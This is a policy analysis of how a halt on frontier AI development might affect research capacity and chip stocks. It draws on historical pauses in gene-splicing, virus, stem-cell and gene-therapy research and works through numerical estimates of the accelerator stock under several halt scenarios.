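The postponed work resumed slowly under the new rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 that forbade some experiments and required special laboratories for others. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months. In 1978 a Harvard team had to travel to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene, because it had no laboratory that met the American rules. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979. This history fits AI Impacts' point that lifting a limit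 in stages also releases capacity in stages.

Companies had done little to prepare. Genentech, which became the best-known gene-splicing company, was founded in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, but it had to file within a year of the first publication. This is weak evidence that AI companies would also fail to prepare, because a gene-splicing industry hardly existed in 1974 and seven months was too short to build one. AI developers already have staff, chips and customers.

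### Two pauses in virus research

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The public alarm led 39 flu researchers to announce a moratorium in January 2012. They intended it to last 60 days, but it lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Seven months after the moratorium ended, Fouchier, Kawaoka and about twenty colleagues announced plans for similar experiments on another strain, H7N9, so both groups had evidently kept the people and ambition they needed.

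The U.S. government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities. The government withheld new money from projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reports that the government also encouraged scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was funding them.

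Officials tied the end of the pause to a new policy. They expected to finish the policy in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014). NIH did not lift the pause until December 2017, a decision covered in Feedstuffs' *NIH lifts funding pause on gain-of-function research*.

The moratorium involved few projects. HHS, the federal health department, reported that NIH had initially identified 18 and that the number might change. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later put the total at 21. He said NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, leaving eleven.

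The exemptions mattered because some of the work had an obvious medical use. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, for example, was adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so that he could test treatments. Nobody seems to have counted the students and technicians who left the affected laboratories. The leaders stayed, since by early 2019 a federal panel had approved new bird-flu projects by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. But senior scientists have permanent posts and usually several grants, so the fact that they stayed is weak evidence that their staff did.

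### American stem-cell research after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Many Americans objected because obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to cell lines that already existed. (A line is a stock of cells, all descended from one embryo, that keeps multiplying in the laboratory.) Most of those lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments.

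The policy did not restrict private or state funding. It also allowed the first federal grants for this research, since the Clinton administration had invited applications but funded none. Scientists therefore lost only funding they had hoped to receive.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to measure the policy's effect. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH report of June 2001 and counted how many papers cited them each year until 2007. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American laboratories had also pioneered that technique in 1998, but the policy did not affect it.

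They then compared papers by authors in the United States with papers by authors elsewhere. If *U* is the number of American papers and *F* the number of foreign ones, the change in the American position is

*R* = (*U*/*F* after the policy) ÷ (*U*/*F* before it)

The policy's effect is roughly *R* for stem cells divided by *R* for RNA interference. The full statistical model also adjusts for the age of each cited paper and for differences between years.

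Suppose American and foreign laboratories each published 100 stem-cell papers before the policy, and 150 and 300 respectively afterwards. The ratio of American to foreign papers would fall from 1 to 0.5. If the same ratio for RNA interference stayed at 1, the estimated effect would be a 50% fall, even though American stem-cell output rose by half. Output can grow and still be far below what it would have been without the policy, as can the stock of chips during a pause.

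| Period | American follow-on research compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–03 | 59% lower |
| 2004–07 | 29% lower |

American output fell furthest below the expected level in 2003, when the gap was about 60%. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

The figure for 2001 is the hardest to attribute to the policy. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach print, so scientists had done most of the research behind that year's papers before August. They suggest that uncertainty around the 2000 presidential election had already discouraged researchers, but the two fields may also have differed for unrelated reasons. The fall in 2002–03 is stronger evidence of the policy's effect, and it also appears when Furman and colleagues compare the stem-cell papers with others from the same journals.

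When they used research on animal and adult stem cells for comparison, they found a clear gap only in 2002–03. They consider this a poor comparison, because a laboratory could easily switch from human embryonic cells to these. Such switching would, however, have helped preserve skills, since a biologist who spent three years growing mouse stem cells would still have known most of what human cells required.

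### How American stem-cell research recovered

Wealthy universities recovered first because they had access to donors. Output from the top 25 averaged about 33% below the expected level, compared with 46% at other American institutions, and had almost caught up soon after 2003. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006. Furman and colleagues think private funding roughly matched federal funding in the years after the policy, although nobody has an exact total.

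Private money was inconvenient for scientists who also had federal grants, because they had to keep the privately funded work separate, which could mean a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because it took time and resources from other work.

Foreign partners also helped American scientists. Papers written jointly by American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, while those with only American authors fell furthest behind. A partner in Britain or Israel could use local funding to work on new stem cell lines, while the American laboratory did the parts its own grants allowed.

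State money came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey became the first state to pay for research projects in December 2005, more than a year after American output had begun to rebound. California voters approved $3 billion in 2004, but lawsuits held up most of it until 2007. Federal money may explain some of the later recovery, since NIH's spending on human embryonic stem cells rose from about $24 million in 2005 to $88 million in 2008.

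The study could not detect researchers who moved to methods that no longer built on the original 16 papers. In 2006 and 2007, Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto, followed by Thomson and others, found ways to make ordinary body cells behave like embryonic ones. Limits on embryonic research had made this alternative more attractive. A cap on large training runs might likewise encourage AI researchers to find methods that need less computing, which would add to a software overhang.

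The study's data end before President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, so they cannot show whether work surged when federal money returned. Any surge would probably have been modest, because the best-funded laboratories were already using new lines.

The recovery of stem-cell research is a better guide to a partial or purely national AI halt than to a strict international one. Donors cannot sustain research that is illegal regardless of who funds it. If only the United States halted, however, its researchers could join foreign projects, as stem-cell biologists did, unless the law also restricted their work abroad.

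### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death

Gene therapy treats disease by delivering a working gene into a patient's cells, often inside a modified virus. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died four days after receiving such a virus in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The Food and Drug Administration stopped the university's gene-therapy trials in January 2000. Three years later, the agency put nearly 30 other trials on hold after children in a French study developed leukemia.

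Investors became wary, but the field shrank less than its reputation suggests. The *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s database lists about 115 new gene therapy trials worldwide in 1999 and about 85 in 2003. Many of those trials took place outside the United States or used methods that the regulator had not stopped.

James Wilson, who ran the institute responsible for Gelsinger's trial, lost his clinical program and much of his staff. He then used money from a drug company to look for safer viruses. One that his laboratory discovered in the early 2000s carries the gene in Zolgensma, which American regulators approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants. The contraction does not explain the whole 20-year delay, because the viruses available in 1999 were not good enough. The case suggests that researchers can stay productive during a halt if they are allowed to work on the problem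 that caused it. AI developers could do something similar if a halt allowed them to run alignment experiments.

### Who leaves when a grant stops

None of these cases provides good data on junior staff. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to junior staff when funding is interrupted. The R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent laboratory, lasts four or five years, after which its holder can apply to renew it. The study covers only grants that NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. About a fifth had a gap of more than 30 days between the old funding and the new, and half of those gaps lasted less than three months.

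The study used university payrolls to identify who worked in each laboratory, and tax records to follow their jobs. It compared people in laboratories that had a funding gap with people in laboratories that had a grant renewed on time in the same year. The sample included about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01 or similar grant, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with more than one.

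| People in laboratories with one grant | Extra share with no American job over the next five years |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.0 percentage points |
| Faculty | 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Graduate students and postdocs | 6.1 points |
| Other staff | 2.6 points |

In laboratories with several grants, a gap had no detectable effect, because the head could pay people from another grant.

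About half of the extra people without a US job had apparently left the country, and among students and postdocs the share was 70%. Most of those who no longer had a US job also published less. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

Tham and colleagues describe the three-point effect as an increase of almost 40% because they compare it with the roughly eight-point rise over the same years in laboratories without a gap. This normal outflow is large because research jobs are often temporary, and the gaps added to it. Some of the early departures from universities would have happened later anyway, and the difference in university employment had disappeared after about two years.

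Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had already started another job by the time the money arrived. If people leave when their next salary is in doubt, laboratories could lose them during even a short halt. By contrast, most salaries continued during the year-long bird-flu pause, and the leading groups were ready to expand soon afterwards. Continued pay may matter more than permission to do a particular experiment, although nobody measured staff losses during the bird-flu pause.

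An AI developer with paying customers resembles a laboratory with several grants, because both can move researchers onto other work. A start-up that depends on investors' hopes for its next model is more like a laboratory with one grant. The figure of three percentage points is not a forecast for a three-year halt. Another laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that "people who are good get picked up by other labs", but during a general halt other AI laboratories would be under the same ban.

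### The American cuts and restrictions of 2025–26

Much larger interruptions followed in 2025. NIH terminated 2,291 grants and withdrew $2.45 billion between February and August, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Full professors held 1,044 of the grants, while assistant professors, postdocs and doctoral students held 630, or 27%.

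Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the terminations fell disproportionately on early-career researchers, but their data do not establish this because they did not compare the terminated grants with all the grants NIH was funding. But the count of grants understates how many trainees lost support, since a professor's grant often pays several. *Impact of NIH Grant Terminations* (2025), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, puts the loss in training and career-development grants alone at $512 million.

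It is too soon to know how many people left science. CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined* reports that fewer investigators had NIH support that year, but someone without an NIH grant may still have a job. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* reports that a court restored some grants. Rebecca Fielding-Miller, who led the survey of 941 affected investigators that the article describes, still feared that the field would lose its trainees.

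Most of those terminations had nothing to do with dangerous experiments, which were restricted separately. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later and prepared to suspend existing awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

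NIH then suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so many scientists had not expected the order to cover it.

The replacement policy was due within 120 days of the order but appeared only in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for the work it classifies as most dangerous, with no end date. The ban has seven categories and could apply to any disease-causing organism, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still suspended more than a year later, in September 2026.

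According to the Chinese report, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expected it to discourage all research on infectious disease. Vague rules can prevent related research as well as the forbidden experiments, because scientists avoid projects that an official might later stop. Other funders may not fill the gap. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the policy's plan to explore controls on privately funded research.

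The scope of an AI halt would also be hard to define. Larsen and Dean's cap would cover safety experiments that also made models more capable, so a cautious company might cut more research than the law required.

### End dates, equipment and money

Official end dates were unreliable in most of these cases. The bird-flu pause lasted about six times as long as planned, and the 2014 funding pause ended roughly two years late. The policy Trump ordered in 2025 was more than ten months late. Only the organizers of the gene-splicing moratorium kept to their timetable. AI researchers might therefore give little weight to an announced end date unless the halt expired automatically by law.

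A long restriction did less harm when researchers could do closely related work. Virologists could study vaccines and natural strains, and stem-cell biologists could use older cell lines. Many AI researchers likewise did related work after the AI winters.

Frontier AI training costs far more than stem-cell research did. Harvard's stem-cell institute awarded about $1.8 million in grants in 2005, and the federal government spent $24 million that year on human embryonic stem cells. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter of 2026. Donors could replace much of the missing money in stem-cell research, but no charity could do so for frontier training, so another company or a foreign government would have to pay.

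A biologist can also keep cell lines frozen for years at little cost and use the same microscopes and incubators for permitted work. AI chips lose value much faster than frozen cells, and a large data center costs far more to maintain than a freezer.

Stem-cell researchers' tools also improved without depending on their purchases. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from almost $100 million in 2001 to about $100,000 in 2009, mostly because of demand from other fields. The researchers could therefore return to federally funded work with much better equipment than they had when the restriction began. Improvements in AI accelerators, by contrast, depend heavily on orders from the developers a halt would stop.

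## Chips in place after a three-year halt: a worked estimate

If a halt cut orders for accelerators, the installed stock could go on growing for some time, because most existing chips would keep working while new ones continued to arrive. One equation covers both effects. Let *S* be the stock at the start of a year, *d* the share of it that owners retire during the year, and *A* the computing performance of the chips they add. Then

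*S*(next year) = (1 − *d*) × *S* + *A*

All the quantities are in computing performance, so one new chip may count for as much as several old ones.

### Four paths from the same start

Suppose the stock is 100 when the halt begins, companies are adding 100 a year, and owners retire 10% of the stock each year.

| Additions in the three years | Stock after one year | After two years | After three years |
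|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 81 | 73 |
| 50, 25 and 12.5 | 140 | 151 | 148 |
| 100, 100 and 100 | 190 | 271 | 344 |
| 100, 200 and 400 (no halt) | 190 | 371 | 734 |

If yearly additions stay level, the stock more than triples but ends at less than half of what it would have been without a halt. If additions halve every year, the stock grows by 48% and ends at a fifth of what it would have been. In either case, an opponent of a pause could cite the growth as accumulation, and a supporter could cite the shortfall as decay.

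When additions halve every year, the stock peaks in the second year. In the third year, owners retire 15 units and add only 12.5. The stock then declines slowly, and if the halt continued on the same terms, it would not fall below 100 until the eighth year. A three-year halt would therefore stop the growth but would not come close to reversing it unless chip deliveries stopped almost completely.

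### The stock at the end of 2026

The real stock is younger than the one in the example and has been growing faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled that year, so companies added about 13 million in 2025. Since 2024 the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued to the end of 2026, companies would add about 33 million that year, bringing the total to about 53 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a similar growth rate for total capacity, 2.6-fold in a year.

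These estimates count chips delivered, some of which are not yet running. About 42 million H100-equivalents would be in operation at the end of 2026 if chips start running three months after sale, or about 33 million if the delay is six months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also does not subtract retired chips, and most of its individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic and ignores memory and the links between chips, which have been improving faster. In the same year that total computing grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

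In the next table, a halt begins in January 2027 with 53 million H100-equivalents in place, and 10% are retired each year. Additions start from the 2026 figure of 33 million.

| Path | Stock at the end of 2029 | Compared with the start | Compared with growth at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 39 million | 0.7 times | 5% |
| Additions halve every year | 64 million | 1.2 times | 8% |
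| Additions stay level for one year, then halve every year | 88 million | 1.7 times | 11% |
| Additions stay level | 128 million | 2.4 times | 16% |
| No halt, level spending | 196 million | 3.7 times | 24% |
| No halt, additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 807 million | 15 times | 100% |

The third path is probably the most realistic if all capabilities research halted and demand for inference was weak. Long contracts would keep chips arriving in the first year, and deliveries would fall later for lack of new orders. If demand for inference kept growing strongly, additions might stay level or even rise.

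Chip makers could lose more than half their AI revenue by 2029 even if their customers kept adding the same amount of computing each year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continued, companies could buy the same 33 million H100-equivalents in 2029 for about 46% of what they spent in 2026.

The bottom row assumes growth that may not be possible. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Three more years of growth at the recent rate of about 70% a year would bring it to nearly $5 trillion. Epoch AI doubts this could happen unless AI greatly accelerated the economy. If spending stayed level, the stock would reach only 196 million without a halt, and a halt with level additions would leave it about a third smaller. The size of the loss therefore depends as much on how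 long the boom would have lasted as on the halt.

In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but growth at the 2026 rate would bring the stock to about 130 million. In the forecast, better chips accounted for 1.35-fold growth a year and making more of them for 1.65-fold. During a halt, chip makers could stop building fabs and still release better designs. If existing fabs made as many accelerators each year as in 2026 and each year's chips were 35% better, the stock would reach 210 million by the end of 2029. To keep additions from growing, a halt would have to stop new construction and also leave existing fabs idle or switch them to other products.

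### The effect of each input

The final stock depends most on how fast additions grow. It is about twenty times larger if additions keep growing at the 2026 rate than if they stop. Retirement rates matter much less when many chips are arriving. With level additions, the stock ends at 152 million if owners retire nothing and 99 million if they retire 25% a year.

When few chips arrive, the retirement rate can determine whether the stock grows. With additions halving every year, the stock ends at 82 million if owners retire no chips and 42 million if they retire 25% a year. It ends smaller than it began if they retire more than about 17% a year.

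A constant rate of 10% may be too high for such a young stock of chips. More than 60% of the computing capacity in place at the end of 2026 would be less than a year old. If no new chips arrived and every chip lasted exactly six years, about 51 million of the 53 million H100-equivalents would still be running at the end of 2029. With a four-year lifespan, 33 million would remain. Falling resale prices are a poor guide to how much capacity is left, because a chip that has lost two-thirds of its value can still do as many calculations as when it was new.

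Old chips become less attractive for frontier training. For Nvidia designs since the V100, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Developers switched to newer chips because they did more work per dollar and per watt.

### The estimate of a run 32,000 times larger

A LessWrong commenter predicted a training run 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause. The commenter multiplied 64 for better hardware, 64 for better algorithms and 8 for bigger budgets, which gives exactly 32,768.

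For hardware, the commenter assumed that Nvidia would release three generations of gaming cards in three years, each four times as good at running AI models as the last. But Nvidia's generations have come about two years apart. At that pace, three years would bring one and a half generations on average, for a gain of 4^1.5, or 8 times.

Even 8 is too high, because the commenter was calculating how much computing a billion dollars would buy, and new chips usually cost more than old ones. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years, which gives a factor of 2.3 over three years. Performance per dollar rose faster for Nvidia's flagship chips, growing seventeenfold between 2016 and 2022, or about fourfold every three years. Some of that gain came from using less precise numbers in AI calculations, which chips can process faster, but developers have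 already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4 and have little room to go lower.

The factor of 8 assumes that the budget for the largest run doubles every year while such runs are illegal. The commenter reasoned that the economic value of AI would become more obvious with time, and called doubling conservative because budgets had been tripling. Strong demand for inference could give developers more money, but budgets might stay level or fall if lenders and investors stopped expecting growth.

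A developer could also raise the budget for one run without spending more in total. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2024. Eight times as much would have been about 56%, which is possible in principle but would have left much less for serving customers and for other research. The factor of 8 is therefore easier to defend than the factor of 64 for hardware, though as a one-time shift of money rather than three years of growth.

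| Factor over three years | Commenter's figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 64 | 2.3 |
| Budget for the largest run | 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Size of the run, leaving out algorithms | 512 | 2.3 to 18 |

The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Without a halt, three more years at that rate would make the largest run 125 times bigger. The commenter's figure of 512 would mean that a halt led to larger runs than uninterrupted growth. On the revised figures, the largest run would grow eighteenfold after the halt. That is much less than without a halt, but it is still almost two years of ordinary growth in one step.

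The commenter argued that algorithms have improved faster than hardware, but reused the hardware figure of 64 for them, which was already too high for hardware. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, so they do not enter the stock equation. How much algorithms improved during the halt would depend mainly on whether it covered research or only large training runs.

### Plan A and the growth of computing during a slowdown

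Some proposals would deliberately let the stock of chips grow. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story of how the world could delay superintelligence until 2040. In the story, the United States and China agree to jointly control the supply of new chips and find the existing ones. They move the chips into data centers that each side can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI capability in step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, says the project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

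Under Plan A, governments restrict dangerous algorithms while the stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that this would make a collapse of the agreement much more dangerous. It calculates that an intelligence explosion would happen about 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040, than if the explosion had happened at the start.

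The calculation rests on two of the AI Futures Project's own assumptions. The first is that computing grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. That is fivefold a year, or roughly a hundredfold by the start of 2033. Forethought then counts one more year at that pace and six at about 0.2 orders of magnitude, which adds another factor of about a hundred by 2040. The second assumption is that every tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. If computing has grown by a factor *C*, the explosion is faster by

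5^(log₁₀ *C*)

A hundredfold increase gives a speedup of 5², or 25, and a ten-thousandfold increase gives 5⁴, or 625. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The 2040 figure is very sensitive to the inputs. The plan gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for its later years, which puts the figure between about 240 and 1,600. If a tenfold increase in computing only doubled the speed, the results would be 4 for 2033 and 16 for 2040.

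Experiments that have to happen one after another also take a fixed time, however many chips are available. If they made up 10% of a year-long intelligence explosion, they would still take 36 or 37 days. Speeding up everything else by a factor of 25 would cut the total to about 50 days, and a factor of 600 would cut it to 37. Forethought's warning about 2033 would still hold, but seven more years of chip building would then add little to the danger.

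The AI Futures Project's main answer is mutually assured compute destruction. America would put nearly all its data centers in a place such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, within America's reach. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other country. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its data centers before it gained a decisive lead.

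Forethought doubts that this threat would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time a very fast intelligence explosion could be over. The cheating country might defend its data centers or copy its models elsewhere. The other government might also decide not to attack, since it would expect to lose its own data centers in return. This last doubt is the hardest to answer, because for the threat to work, a government would have to destroy fabs and automated factories as well as data centers, at enormous cost to its own economy, when its rival might already be ahead.

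Forethought would rather begin by banning new fabs and data centers and letting AI improve slowly through software. Governments could allow more chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable chips that already existed. Forethought accepts that this approach has a drawback, because large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones that do more of their reasoning in a form people cannot read. In an online discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project said that shutting down AI development altogether "might even be better than Plan A". But it did not make a shutdown its main proposal, partly because it expects such an agreement to be unstable.

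The criticism applies much less to a halt that reduces chip orders. Plan A's chip stock grows fivefold a year in the early 2030s, about twice as fast as the real stock grew in 2026, because under the plan AI is expected to speed up the whole economy. In the earlier estimate where yearly additions stay constant, the stock grows 2.4-fold in three years. By Forethought's formula, an intelligence explosion after that halt would be about 1.9 times faster than one on the day the halt began. If additions halved every year, it would be only about 1.1 times faster.

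### From the installed stock to the first training run

The first training run after a halt would not necessarily grow in proportion to the world's stock of chips. Suppose a developer controls 10% of the world's accelerators, close to OpenAI's share in 2025, and uses half of them for research when the halt begins. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference that year. The developer would have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for research from a world stock of 53 million.

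During the halt, the company moves nearly all its chips to customers. If annual additions stay level, its 10% share grows to 12.8 million H100-equivalents after three years, 2.4 times what it had before. Suppose customer contracts let it free only a quarter of these in the first few months after the halt. It would then have 3.2 million for research, about 20% more than before the halt. If annual additions had instead halved every year, it would have 1.6 million for research, fewer than before the halt. It could free more chips as contracts ended or by paying customers to leave early, so its largest training run might come a year or so after the first one after the halt.

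The chips also have to be in places where they can work together. The largest AI data center known in mid-2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, roughly 2% of all the AI computing power sold by then. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and three more years at that pace would multiply it by about 35. Developers want such large sites mainly for training. Companies can serve customers from many smaller sites, so during a halt they would have little reason to build even larger ones, even if they kept buying chips. A developer could train across several sites, but the links between them are slower than those inside one building.

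Power limits how quickly developers can add new chips. That largest site could draw about 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. If it takes three months to install a chip, about 11 million H100-equivalents would be awaiting installation at the end of 2026, and at the same rate they would need roughly 17 gigawatts. Newer chips use less electricity for the same work, but a developer that ordered millions of them for the end of a halt would still need sites with enough power to run them. A developer that had kept a large site running inference could avoid most of this delay by moving its inference customers to smaller sites and starting its first training run on chips that already had power and fast connections.
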